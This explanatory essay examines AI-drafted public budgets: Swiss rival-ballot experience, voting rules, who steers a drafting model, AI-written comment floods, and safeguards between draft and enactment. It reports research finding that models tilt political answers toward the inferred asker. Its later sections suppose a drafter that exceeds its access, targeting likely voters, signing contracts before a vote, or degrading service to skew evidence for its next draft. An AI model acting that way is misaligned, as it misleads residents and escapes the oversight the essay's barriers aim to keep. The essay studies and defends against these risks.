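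In March 2026 Swiss voters used the newer ballot to decide on cash. The Swiss Freedom Movement had proposed an initiative to guarantee coins and banknotes in the constitution, and the government and parliament responded with their own wording. Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026) reports that more than 73 per cent approved the official text, while the initiative failed with 45.6 per cent. According to Swissinfo, the movement's leader, Richard Koller, still called the result a success because cash was now in the constitution.

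Three Swiss cantons have used the same ballot in reverse, which is closer to what the bus town needs. After parliament writes a law, citizens who dislike part of it can put a complete rival text on the ballot by gathering signatures. Bern, which has roughly 700,000 voters, requires 10,000 signatures within three months of the law's publication. In the small canton of Nidwalden, 250 are enough for most laws. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has ruled that Bern's parliament may set the date on which a citizens' text takes effect but, in principle, may not change its content.

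In the test case, parliament's draft would be 80 and citizens could file 50. If both passed, the tie-break question would choose 50. The table shows five real votes from Switzerland. The cantonal votes come from Glaser and colleagues, and the national vote comes from a legal note by Šedová (2026), *Swiss reject "cash initiative" but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply*.

| Vote | Yes to the official text | Yes to the citizens' text | Share preferring the citizens' text in the tie-break | Which text won |
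|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nidwalden 1997, size of the government | 69.4% | 56.9% | 42.7% | Official |
| Bern 2004, public employees' pay | 51.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% | Official |
| Bern 2008, income and wealth tax | 60.6% | 54.3% | 50.9% | Citizens' |
| Bern 2011, vehicle tax | 52.7% | 50.4% | 50.1% | Citizens', but the canton repeated the vote |
| Switzerland 2026, cash | 73.4% | 45.6% | 37.4% | Official |

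By 2022, voters in Bern had chosen the citizens' rival text in 7 of 11 cases, according to Année Politique Suisse. In Nidwalden, none of the eight citizens' texts up to 2016 won. Nidwalden's parliament may have been writing laws closer to what its voters wanted.

### How drafters get around the tie-break

The Bern vote on public employees' pay produced a majority cycle. Current law gave all employees an automatic rise every year. Parliament wanted to link rises to performance, while the citizens' text would have kept half of the money for automatic rises. A majority preferred parliament's text to current law, and a majority preferred the citizens' text to parliament's. But the citizens' text narrowly lost to current law on its own yes-or-no question, so parliament's text took effect.

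Bochsler suspects tactical voting. The right-wing parties behind parliament's text told supporters to vote against the citizens' text, although it went halfway towards what they wanted. If a few thousand more of their voters had supported the citizens' text, it would have won. Some people may have sincerely thought that a mixed pay system would combine the faults of both, and results by municipality can't show what each voter was thinking. But the parties had good reason to give this advice.

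Supporters of a high bus budget could do the same. If the draft proposed 78 and the citizens' text proposed 50, they could vote against the citizens' text, along with the residents who would rather keep 20. If the citizens' text failed and the draft passed, the tie-break answers would not count.

In *A Better Cycle-Breaker for Swiss Democracy?*, Gersbach, Casado Noguerales and Schenk (2024) propose that the middle option, normally the compromise, should win when there is a cycle. They prove that when everyone votes sincerely under this rule, no group can gain by voting tactically together. The citizens' text would have won the Bern vote under this rule. But somebody has to decide which option is in the middle, which is easy for total spending and much harder when one budget favours evening buses, another the hospital and a third lower fares.

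Parliament can also block competing proposals from citizens. Under the rules Glaser and colleagues describe, citizens could not file a variant if Bern's parliament put one of its own on the ballot beside its main text. Critics accused parliament of doing this tactically in 2000, when a citizens' text was already under discussion. Parliament had used a variant only three times by 2016, so there is little evidence of regular abuse. In May 2022, Bern held a vote on giving citizens' texts priority.

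The vehicle-tax vote shows how fragile a close result can be. The citizens' text won the tie-break by 363 votes, while 20,339 people left that question blank. A court ordered a recount, but 29 municipalities had already destroyed ballot papers. The canton therefore voted again the next year, and the citizens' text won more clearly.

### Who gets to write the rival text

Zurich gave citizens the right to propose rival texts in its constitution of 2005 and abolished that right in 2012. A committee of its parliament, the Kantonsrat Zürich, complained that the low signature requirement made the right especially convenient for parties already in parliament, which could lose a debate in the chamber and then put their version to voters. The committee preferred abolition to a rule that two members, Germann and Ziegler (2009), had proposed in *Konstruktives Referendum in der Kantonsverfassung*. Their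 rule would have required 4,000 signatures within 70 days for a text that covered one subject, obeyed higher law and was not obviously unworkable.

In May 2011, the canton's voters faced three main questions and three tie-breaks because two parties had each launched a rival to the same tax law. They rejected all three texts. Glaser and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the three cantons' experience that fears of a weakened parliament and overwhelmed voters were exaggerated. In 2000, only 34 per cent of voters supported introducing the right at the national level.

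AI could make such ballots much more common. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026), the political scientist David Altman argues that the need for legal expertise used to filter out most initiatives, but that one person with a subscription to a language model can now write one. He probably overstates how polished the results are, since ChatGPT left a key word undefined in Porto Alegre's water-meter law, though that was an early model. But even flawed rival texts could fill a ballot. Residents with the time and money to gather signatures would then have much of the agenda-setting power that the town took from its drafter.

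A citizens' initiative goes further than a rival text because residents also choose the question. They could ask for a vote on the 11.40 even if the drafting system had never mentioned it. If they could only propose alternatives to the official budget, the system would still control the subject of the vote.

### Ranking several drafts

With more than two drafts, a ranking is easier to fill in than a long list of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the choices are 30, 55, 80 and the default of 20. If the town compares them in pairs, 55 wins, because in each pairing a majority of voters is closer to 55 than to the other option. A rule that eliminates the draft with the fewest first choices might remove 55 first, as it would have removed the compromise statement in the Habermas Machine example.

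The default needs to be on the ballot too. Otherwise residents can choose among the drafts but can no longer reject all of them.

Nidwalden asks voters to rank rival texts in case more than one passes. In 2013, two texts challenged parliament's plan for electing its members. Up to 1,612 people, almost 13 per cent of those voting, skipped one of the comparisons. Only parliament's plan won a majority, so the rankings did not matter, but in a closer vote such abstentions could decide the result.

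An approval ballot is simpler. Residents tick every option they can accept, and the one with the most ticks wins. If everyone ticks whatever they prefer to the default, people who want more than 50 tick 80, and people who want more than 37.5 tick 55, so 55 gets more ticks. But supporters of 80 can help their favourite by leaving 55 unticked. The result then depends on how many options people choose to tick as well as on what they want.

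### Giving up a vote to make a proposal

Gersbach designed a procedure called Propose or Vote, in which anyone may make a proposal but loses the right to vote by doing so. If several people propose, a lottery picks two of the proposals and everyone who kept their vote chooses between them. If only one person proposes, that proposal takes effect automatically. If nobody proposes, a randomly chosen member's favourite policy takes effect.

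With an odd number of members, if the median voter proposes 50 and everyone else keeps their vote, nobody has a reason to do anything different. Anyone else's proposal would lose to 50, and if the median voter stayed silent, the random choice might produce 5 or 95.

With an even number of voters, the procedure can go wrong. In an example from Gersbach, converted to the bus scale, four people have favourites of 10, 20, 80 and 90. The two at the ends propose 10 and 90, each of the others votes for the nearer proposal, and a coin toss breaks the tie. None of the four can get a better result by changing only their own choices. Gersbach's remedy is to make the number of voters odd by adding an artificial voter, a machine with a randomly drawn preference. He proves that 50 is then the only stable result, provided that people vote on the proposals in successive rounds until one is left. The bus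 town lets only citizens vote, so to use this remedy it would have to accept that a machine might break a tie.

Gersbach knows of no place that uses the full procedure. His proof assumes a single scale and that everyone's favourite is public knowledge, but few residents of a real town would know that they were the median voter. Giving up one vote among thousands is also almost no sacrifice, and a drafting system could write a budget for anyone who asked. If residents' favourites were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and hundreds of people proposed their own, the better of two random proposals would be about 17 points from 50 on average, which is still better than the lone drafter's 30.

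The rule about single proposals would be dangerous in the bus town. If the drafting system counted as a proposer and no resident proposed an alternative, the budget it drafted would take effect without a vote.

### Waiting periods, expiry dates and higher thresholds

Altman would require a waiting period for organised public debate between the day an initiative qualifies for the ballot and the day of the vote. His example of a rushed vote is Qatar's referendum of November 2024, held a few weeks after the emir announced it. In that referendum, 90.6 per cent of voters chose to abolish elections to the country's legislative council. The example is weak evidence for the remedy, because a longer debate might have changed little in a country that bans political parties.

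Better evidence for a waiting period comes from the persuasion experiments, in which most of the AI's effect had disappeared when researchers asked again months later. A waiting period also gives the minibus passengers time to find the word "scheduled" and tell others about it. It can stop a draft of 90 from passing because residents mistook it for 80, but a draft that really is 80 would still pass. But it also leaves a bad default in force longer, and the side with more money can use the extra weeks to campaign.

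A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a fixed date unless voters or legislators renew it. If residents misjudged an expensive lease on electric buses, they could later reconsider the rules behind it, although the town might still owe the payments. Switzerland limits the duration of urgent laws that parliament puts into force immediately. Voters approved the country's Covid-19 law and later extensions of it in three referendums between 2021 and 2023.

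A sunset clause can give the drafter more power, depending on what happens when the law expires. If the bus budget expires and nothing replaces it, the drafter can pass a budget of 100, which was Romer and Rosenthal's worry about zero-base budgeting. If the old budget of 20 returns instead, the drafter can again pass 80. A sunset clause is therefore safer if it guarantees a new vote and keeps the service running in the meantime, but then the law doesn't really expire.

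A *supermajority* rule requires more than a simple majority of the votes. Suppose 60 per cent of residents want to spend at least 42 and the town sets the threshold at 60 per cent. The drafter has to satisfy the resident who wants to spend 42, which is 22 more than the default, so the most it can pass falls from 80 to 64. Higher thresholds can also protect minorities. A threshold above two-thirds would have stopped the drafter from taking away all of South's buses with only the votes of North and Centre.

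The same rule protects the default, however bad it is. If 45 per cent of residents wanted to keep spending at 20, the other 55 per cent could not raise it under a 60 per cent rule. In Switzerland, constitutional changes need a majority of cantons as well as of voters. In November 2020 an initiative on companies' responsibility for harm abroad won 50.7 per cent of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

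A high threshold can also make sending drafts back less useful to voters. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* points out that such a threshold may leave the drafter with fewer credible revisions to offer after a rejection. Voters then have less reason to wait for a better offer, so the drafter can demand more in the first one.

### A procedure for the bus budget

The bus town could combine four of these rules: a protected default, rival drafts, a waiting period and a ranked ballot.

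1. On 1 September the town publishes the drafting system's budget. The default is last year's budget, adjusted for prices.
2. Until 15 October, any group may file a complete rival budget with signatures from 2 per cent of voters. Nobody may sign for more than one. An independent auditor checks that each budget balances, and the two rivals with the most signatures go on the ballot.
3. Nobody may change a text after 15 October. Residents have six weeks to read and argue.
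4. On the last Sunday in November, residents rank the three budgets and the default. An option that beats each of the others in pairs wins. If there is a cycle, the Schulze method decides.

Suppose the drafting system offers a budget of 80, residents file budgets of 55 and 35, and the default is still 20 after the adjustment. Voters who want less than 67.5 prefer 55 to 80, those who want more than 45 prefer it to 35, and those who want more than 37.5 prefer it to 20. Each group includes the median voter and forms a majority, so 55 wins each pairwise vote. A drafter that expected rivals would probably have offered something much closer to 50.

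If nobody files a rival, 80 can still pass. The drafter's allies could also gather signatures for 78 and 79 and take both places on the ballot. Supporters of 80 could rank 55 below the default to create a cycle, as the parties in Bern may have done. An organised opposition would make the first two problems less likely but do less to prevent the third.

Residents who wanted to read all four six-page budgets would need 72 minutes at three minutes a page, plus time to discuss them and check the figures. The sponsors of a rival would have six weeks to write a balanced budget and collect their signatures. If the town used the procedure for ten measures of this length every year, each voter would have 240 pages to read, which would take 12 hours, so the town would probably have to reserve the procedure for the budget and a few other large decisions.

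## Who controls the drafting system?

Even in a town that allows rival budgets, most of the argument will be about the one the town publishes on 1 September. The drafting system writes that budget, but many people influence what it writes. A company trained the model, a clerk wrote its instructions, a councillor chose the question, a vendor installed the latest update, and two thousand residents (or people pretending to be residents) sent comments. The economists' agenda setter is a single actor with a single aim, but in the bus town any of these people may hold that power, and residents may not know who does.

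### The company that trains the model

Researchers often measure a model's politics with a questionnaire written for people. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), every model tested scored as economically left and socially libertarian. The likely cause is the training text, much of which is online writing from Western societies.

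*PoliticsBench* (2026) used 20 role-play scenarios instead. On a scale from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of the eight models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, averaged about -8, but its scores varied so widely that this could be chance. Studies of longer text give similar results. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites one that compared AI-written text with the language of US legislators and found the AI's text closer to that of the Democrats.

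Researchers disagree about how much these scores reveal. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used a test in which a model that ignored the content of the questions would score near the centre, so a moderate score may only mean the model didn't answer reliably. The larger models still mostly leaned left and libertarian, but the study doesn't treat this as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

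*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) raises a more serious doubt. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and checked whether each model answered more like Democrats or Republicans. They then took the 500 questions that most divided the parties and added a sentence about who was asking.

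| Who the model was told was asking | Share of questions on which its answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher | Within 5 points of the above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the researchers asked the models to describe the person behind an ordinary test question, 94 per cent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. Part of the measured leaning may come from models' tendency to agree with whoever seems to be asking. But a model's account of its own answers is weak evidence, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the leaning is real when nobody states a political identity. In *PoliticsBench*, no model's score moved by more than 8.5 points between the role-play's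 first and last stages, so a model may be fairly consistent until something in the prompt changes.

None of these tests had a model draft a law or a budget. A model that gives liberal answers about immigration might draft an ordinary bus timetable, or it might favour low fares over low taxes without anyone noticing. The town could find out only by testing the drafts.

### The clerk who writes the instructions

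If one sentence about the asker can change a model's answers this much, a clerk who adds "You are drafting for a conservative council" might influence the budget more than the model's developer did. Instructions can also favour somebody without mentioning politics. Suppose the town has £200,000 to spend, and each of the two thousand comments asks for one of three things.

| Request | Comments | From people with no other way to travel | Cost |
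|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old fare | 1,100 | 60 | £120,000 |
| Add the hospital line | 600 | 150 | £80,000 |
| Keep the evening buses | 300 | 240 | £80,000 |

One clerk writes, "Fund what residents ask for most often." The system keeps the old fare, adds the hospital line and cuts the evening buses. Another clerk writes, "Start with what matters most to residents who have no other way to travel." The system keeps the evening buses and adds the hospital line, which leaves £40,000. Keeping the old fare would cost three times that, so the fare goes up.

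The leaflet could truthfully describe either budget as based on two thousand residents' comments. Both instructions are reasonable, and both clerks may have thought they were only explaining the task. But the choice of instruction determines whether the night nurse keeps her bus, and residents vote only on the resulting budget.

### The official who picks the question

The official who chooses the question put to the drafting system has more influence than the clerk who writes its instructions. The system can propose an increase if the question is "What should the town spend on buses next year?" But asking "How can the town save £50,000 on buses?" makes every request for better service irrelevant before the system has read it, and the clerk's instructions then only affect which cuts the system proposes.

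Somebody also decides whether to use an AI system for the job at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies this decision as the first point in an AI system's development at which the people it affects should have a say. The paper proposes letting them set conditions in advance, such as a maximum level of bias, that a finished system must meet before anyone uses it. In the bus town, residents could require the system to pass a test on old budgets before it drafted a new one.

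### The vendor that updates the model

Buterin warns that putting an AI in charge may in practice put whoever can upgrade it in charge. Suppose residents agree in March to let a particular system draft the budget, and in August the vendor replaces the model inside it. The same comments and instructions may now produce a different draft. A vendor with an interest in the result could try several versions and install the one that wrote the budget it preferred, while residents still saw the same name on the website.

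The vendor could change the result without any political motive, for example by switching to a cheaper model that is worse at noticing unusual comments. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries about outages, sudden model changes, and the leverage vendors gain when a democratic process depends on them. A town with one supplier and a budget due in September, for instance, has little power to negotiate the price.

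Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that the underlying problem is a shortage of technical staff in public bodies. These bodies write loose specifications, which vendors interpret generously, and they routinely waive their right to audit the software or use that right poorly. Weinberg compares this to privatising electoral infrastructure. He doesn't survey actual contracts, so it is hard to know how common the problem is.

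A town could insist on using one version of the model from the start of the consultation until the vote. But that version's faults would remain throughout, and the town would need the vendor's agreement to keep running an old model.

### The people who send the comments

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution authority voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The authority usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. This time it received more than 20,000 opposing the rules, all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about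 the comments.

CiviClick denies that AI wrote the letters in this campaign, and its chief executive suggested that the three people might have forgotten. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false. Insiders at the authority thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But one member who voted against the rules said the rules would have made household appliances more expensive, and she could have objected for that reason without the emails. The case shows how little an agency may know about who is writing to it, whether or not AI wrote the letters.

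A drafting system that counts comments would be easier to influence than a board. Under the first clerk's instruction, the hospital line is funded because 600 people asked for it and only 300 asked for the evening buses. A pub landlord who wanted the evening buses for his customers would need 301 forged letters to reverse that, and he could use a language model to write them in an afternoon, each one different.

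*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) examines submissions to 12 government services between 2018 and 2025. "Agentic flooding" here means a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service, made possible because AI agents reduce the effort of sending them. The figures are consistent with widespread flooding but can't show that AI caused it. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025. But many of those claims may come from people with a good case who were previously put off by the paperwork, and honest claims can overwhelm a service as well as fraudulent ones.

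California responded with California Legislature's *SB 1159* (2026), which the governor approved on 30 September. The law bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency, and it lets agencies treat messages from bots differently from messages from people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Residents may still use ChatGPT to improve a letter, as long as they don't write far more often than an ordinary person would. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), so nobody yet knows whether it works. Lawmakers admitted that AI-written letters are increasingly hard to detect. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it created barriers to participation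 without doing much about fraud, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused environmental records, tried a simpler measure in April 2026. The office stopped accepting appeals by email, leaving only post and a web form. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages in which one official pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the form. Another hoped the form would at least make long appeals quicker to scan, and a third worried about accessibility. The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated appeals. Each appeal costs €50, which probably deters mass submissions better than the form does, but a town that charged €50 to comment on its bus service would deter many of the people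 who depend on it.

### One person, one submission

Chris Schmitz, a researcher on AI in government, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the obvious way to stop flooding is "to just get every citizen to say one thing". The landlord could then submit only one letter, however many he wrote. But the town would have to ask for identification to check that every comment came from a different real person.

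Some residents would stop commenting. The night nurse may not want to criticise the hospital's shift times under her name, and the town would have a list of who had said what about its policies. People without papers, or without the patience for another login, would not be counted, although they are probably more likely than most to need a bus.

The town could reduce the loss of privacy by copying postal voting, which in many places uses two envelopes. An official checks the name on the outer envelope, then separates it from the sealed inner one before anyone reads the contents. Online, the town could check each resident's identity and issue a one-time code without recording who received which code, so each comment would arrive with a valid code but no name. Residents could still sell or lend their codes, and in a small town a comment about working nights on the children's ward may identify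 its writer.

Even perfect identity checks wouldn't make the comments representative, because people who write to a town hall about buses differ from people who don't. The town could instead pay a random sample of residents to answer, as Konya and colleagues did in their collective dialogues, and use open comments only to collect ideas and objections. Because repeating an idea in 301 letters doesn't improve it, forged letters would then be much less useful.

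*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar approach for American regulations. An AI system would group comments by the issue they raise and flag near-copies sent by one organisation. The agency would answer each substantial objection instead of each letter, and disclose how much weight it gave to different kinds of comment. Nobody has tested the whole scheme, and the grouping could hide an unusual comment like the night nurse's.

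### Publishing the instructions and repeating the draft

The simplest remedy for a biased instruction is to publish it. In Porto Alegre, once Rosário's 49-word request to ChatGPT was public, anyone could compare it with the eight articles and see which policies he had never asked for. That comparison would have helped the councillors before they voted. In the bus town, residents who saw "Fund what residents ask for most often" on the ballot leaflet could at least argue about whether it was the right rule.

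Publishing everything may expose medical details or complaints about employers in the comments. It also lets campaigners see the instruction and write to fit it. Under the second clerk's rule, the landlord's forged letters would all claim to be from people with no car.

Polis, an open-source program that Taiwan's public consultation project vTaiwan has used, makes part of the process visible by letting participants watch as it groups them by opinion. Weinberg considers it only a partial model because tools for checking the results afterwards are still underdeveloped. He would also return every AI summary to participants for correction before decision-makers saw it.

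The British government says its AI program Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds of expert time per response, so the experts can hardly have read them all. A check like this could catch a badly chosen theme, but it could easily miss a rare comment that the program had put under the wrong theme.

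Residents could check more if they could run the drafting system themselves. They would need the exact model version, the instructions, the comments and the settings that control how much its output varies between runs. Suppose an auditor ran the same request a hundred times. If 97 drafts cut the 11.40, the cut would follow fairly directly from the instructions and the model. If only 52 did, chance would have largely determined whether the cut appeared on the ballot. Towns could offer this check today with a model run on their own computers, though no government is reported to have done so for a draft law. Repeated runs can't show whether a draft is fair, since a biased system can produce the same biased budget every time.

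### Auditors and second opinions

An independent auditor could look for bias more directly by changing one thing at a time, as Törnberg and Schimmel did. The auditor might swap the names of two districts in the comments, or tell the system that a different party controlled the council, and see whether the budget changed. Testing with a single standard prompt wouldn't be enough, because a system could appear balanced on that prompt and then lean sharply once the clerk's instructions mentioned who the draft was for.

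Researchers have audited language models many times, but these audits concern general political questions. Weinberg notes that no international standard exists for certifying AI tools used in public deliberation. He would require independent tests showing that a tool preserves dissenting and unusual comments about as well as human summarisers do, and would bar any tool that failed. Mondaq's *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026) lists two new California laws on state oversight of independent AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, though neither is specifically about drafting systems.

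Asking several companies' models for a draft is another way to look for bias. If one budget cuts the evening buses and another keeps them, residents learn that somebody had to make a choice. Agreement is less informative, because models from different companies tend to lean the same way. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, the six models were only 7 points apart when users gave no identity, but a single sentence identifying the user as conservative moved each model by at least 28. A town might therefore get more variety from one model with three different instructions than from three models with the same one. This is a guess, because the tests used survey questions rather than budgets, but it would be easy to check.

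### Public ownership

Weinberg wants governments and foundations to pay for open-source deliberation platforms under public control, so that no company can withdraw or alter them. He also wants citizens' contributions to stay under the law of the place they come from, and he wants to bar companies from reusing them without democratic permission. Polis shows that open-source software can support public consultation, but it maps opinions and doesn't draft laws.

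A town could already run an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The vendor could not then change the model or switch it off. But the original developer's training would still influence every draft unless a public body trained its own model, which would cost far more than any town could afford.

Public ownership would also not stop the clerk or the councillor from steering the drafts. A council that wants to cut evening buses can give a public model the same instruction as a private one, and may find it easier to keep the instruction secret with no outside company to leak it. To prevent this, someone other than the council would have to control the system's settings, such as an independent office or a group of residents chosen by lot.

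### Letting citizens set the standing instructions

Citizens could also decide what the drafting system should aim for in every draft. Anthropic partly tried this in 2023, when members of the public proposed and rated principles for a model. But Bachmann and colleagues object that the method offered no formal guarantees about how it combined people's views. They would treat the choice of principles as a *multi-winner vote*, an election that fills several places at once, with the principles as candidates.

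The counting rule can greatly change which instructions the drafting system receives. Suppose residents must pick five standing instructions from a list. Sixty per cent tick the same five, all about low fares and reliable commuter services, and the other 40 per cent tick a different five, about evening buses and disabled passengers. If the five with the most ticks win, the majority gets all of them. A proportional rule would give the majority three and the minority two, so the drafting system would have to consider night workers in every budget.

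Some standing instructions contain a number, such as the largest share of service a district may lose in a year. For such numbers, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median. If five residents answer 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent. The resident who wants 30 gains nothing by saying 90, because the middle answer stays the same.

They also propose a way to test whether the system takes any notice of its instructions. They describe an AI system as a function

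f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is the task, each P is one person's stated preferences and Y is the result. In the bus town, X would be the accounts and the request for a budget, and Y the draft. One of their conditions, *participation*, requires that nobody gets a draft she likes less because she stated her preferences. Another, *unanimity*, rules out a draft if everyone prefers another possible one. Language models are too unpredictable to meet such conditions every time, so a tester would count how often they fail. The tester could also ask for a draft without any residents' preferences, f(X), and compare the two. If everybody liked that one better, the consultation would have made the budget worse.

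All of this is still theory, because Bachmann and colleagues tested no system. Residents can't compare thousands of pairs of budgets, so in practice a model would have to predict which ones they preferred, and it could get the fifth resident's preferences wrong again. The researchers' framework also excludes the company that controls the system from the people whose preferences it counts, because that company chooses the function. Somebody still has to write the list of principles that residents choose from, and no counting rule can select a principle, such as "protect people who travel at night," that was left off the list.

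## What keeps the drafting system from acting on its own drafts?

Even if residents choose the drafting system's standing instructions, the system produces only a text, which somebody has to put into force. The text could change before it becomes the timetable, or it could take effect without a real vote. The bus town can put a barrier at each step between draft and timetable.

| Step | Barrier | What it prevents |
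|---|---|---|
| Publishing the draft | The text freezes on a fixed date and gets a digital fingerprint | Late changes that nobody reads |
| Explaining it | People, or a separate AI system, write the leaflet | The drafter promoting its own draft |
| Voting and counting | The drafting system can't reach the voter roll or the ballots | Drafts aimed at likely voters, and tampering |
| Passing | Silence never counts as a yes | Laws that pass because nobody was paying attention |
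| Certifying | A named official checks the text and the result, then signs | Enacting the wrong text |
| Entering it in the legal register | Only the official's staff can change the register | Changes after the vote |
| Carrying it out | Other people and systems hold the money and run the buses | Action on a draft that nobody approved |

Most of what keeps the drafting system from acting on its own drafts is ordinary office routine. A clerk who wanted to alter a budget after the vote would probably have to get past several colleagues, but software with the password to the legal register could do it in a second.

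### The text voted on and the text enacted

Both chambers of the US Congress must pass a bill in the same form before the president can sign it, but this apparently didn't happen with the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. According to the D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, the two chambers voted on slightly different texts because of a clerk's error in the House's version. The Justice Department's brief in the case, *Public Citizen v. United States Dist. Ct*, places the alleged error in a provision that let Medicare pay for rented medical equipment for 13 months. Public Citizen, a consumer group that objected to higher court fees elsewhere in the Act, sued to have the whole law declared invalid.

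It lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutionality of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005* (2007) explains that, under a Supreme Court rule from 1892, courts do not question whether Congress passed a text that the presiding officers of both chambers have signed. If the bus town had a similar rule, its official could sign a budget containing a clause that residents had never seen, and courts would treat the budget as approved.

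A digital fingerprint, or *hash*, makes such a mistake easy to detect. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Replacing "scheduled" with "town" in clause 9 would give a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to write a second text with the same fingerprint as the first. The town would publish the fingerprint when it froze the budget in October. After the vote, anyone could use a free program to compute the enacted text's fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

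Propylon's *Safely Transitioning to Paperless Laws and Regulations* describes publishing hashes, or fingerprints, on a secure website as one of two common ways to authenticate laws online. The other is a digitally signed PDF, which the US federal government and California use. A website alone is a weak safeguard because anyone who controls it could replace both the text and its fingerprint, so the town could also print the fingerprint in the local newspaper.

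Some governments already have to offer a check of this kind. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2025) requires the official publisher to give readers a way to confirm that an official electronic text is unaltered. NYU Tandon, the engineering school that developed The Archive Framework, reports that Maryland was the first state to protect its online regulations with it. The framework detects tampering, preserves earlier versions, and can require several people to approve each update with their own digital keys. Baltimore and Washington, D.C. used it before Maryland did, according to the University of Wisconsin Law School (2025).

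These systems protect a law after its official publication, but the American error happened earlier, between two votes. In Minnesota, anyone who disputes an authenticated text has to prove it isn't authentic, so a wrong text with a valid fingerprint could be harder to correct than a wrong text without one. The bus town therefore needs to take the fingerprint before the vote, and the official needs to check the final text against it before signing.

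### What the drafter can reach

To write the budget, the drafting system has to read the accounts, the passenger counts and the comments, and save one file. Any further access gives it influence that residents didn't agree to.

The system could use the voter roll to see which residents usually vote, then use a preference model to write a budget for those people and neglect everyone else. Access to public money would be more dangerous. If the system could sign contracts, it could lease the electric buses in September, and residents would still owe the payments even if they voted no in November. Rejecting the budget would then leave residents worse off than it would have before the lease, so the system could get a more extreme budget approved.

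If the drafting system also ran the buses, it could influence the evidence for its next draft. If it kept sending the 11.40 bus out late, fewer people would take it, and next year's draft could cite the low passenger numbers as a reason to cut the route. This could happen by accident, for example if the system gave the morning routes priority when there weren't enough drivers. An outside body could count the passengers, but it is simpler to have someone else run the service.

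### Silence, turnout and the official who signs

In the United Kingdom, many of the detailed rules that ministers make become law unless Parliament objects, usually within 40 days. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. It seems more likely that few members read the rules than that members approved of nearly all of them. If the town's drafts took effect unless residents objected, residents would probably object about as rarely.

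Low turnout can have nearly the same effect as silence. If only 500 of the town's 10,000 voters take part, a draft could bind everyone with 251 votes. A minimum turnout of, say, 40 per cent would prevent this, but it gives opponents a reason to stay at home. If 3,000 people want the draft and 2,000 don't, it passes when they all vote but fails when the opponents stay away, because turnout is then only 30 per cent. Italy has a rule like this for referendums that repeal laws, and opponents often urge people not to vote.

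It is safer to require a minimum number of yes votes, such as a quarter of all voters. The 3,000 supporters would then be enough whether or not their opponents turned out. A dull but necessary measure might still fail for lack of interest, so the result of a failed vote has to be tolerable.

The certifying official should check only whether the fingerprints match, the count is complete and the draft reached the threshold. An official who could also refuse to sign a budget because they thought it unwise would have a veto over the voters. The official might sign without checking, as many people do when a machine has prepared the papers, so the town could allow two weeks for challenges before the signature becomes final.

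### What the vote leaves open

Suppose residents approve a budget that promises "a reasonable evening service where demand is adequate". To turn this into a timetable, the bus company's scheduling software uses a minimum of 12 passengers per trip, a number residents never voted on. The 11.40 bus carries nine on average, so it stops running in February. When a night nurse complains, the town's chatbot tells her that the approved budget allows the cut.

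In this case, one AI system wrote the detailed rule and another interpreted the law, and together they decided the issue the nurse cared about most. The first barriers in the table all worked, because the text she voted on is identical to the text in the register.

Governments regularly leave this sort of gap. In the United States, departments fill it with regulations, and the Department of Transportation plans to have Gemini draft them, with officials rather than citizens approving the result. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that the plan would let language models make decisions, not just support the officials who make them. ProPublica quotes the department's general counsel as saying that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini.

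A town can reduce the gap by delegating less. The budget could prohibit cutting an evening trip unless it has averaged fewer than five passengers for three months. Whoever runs the buses then has little to decide, but the budget grows from six pages to twenty, and fewer residents read it. Precise rules also work badly when something unexpected happens, such as a bridge closure that keeps passengers away for the whole three months.

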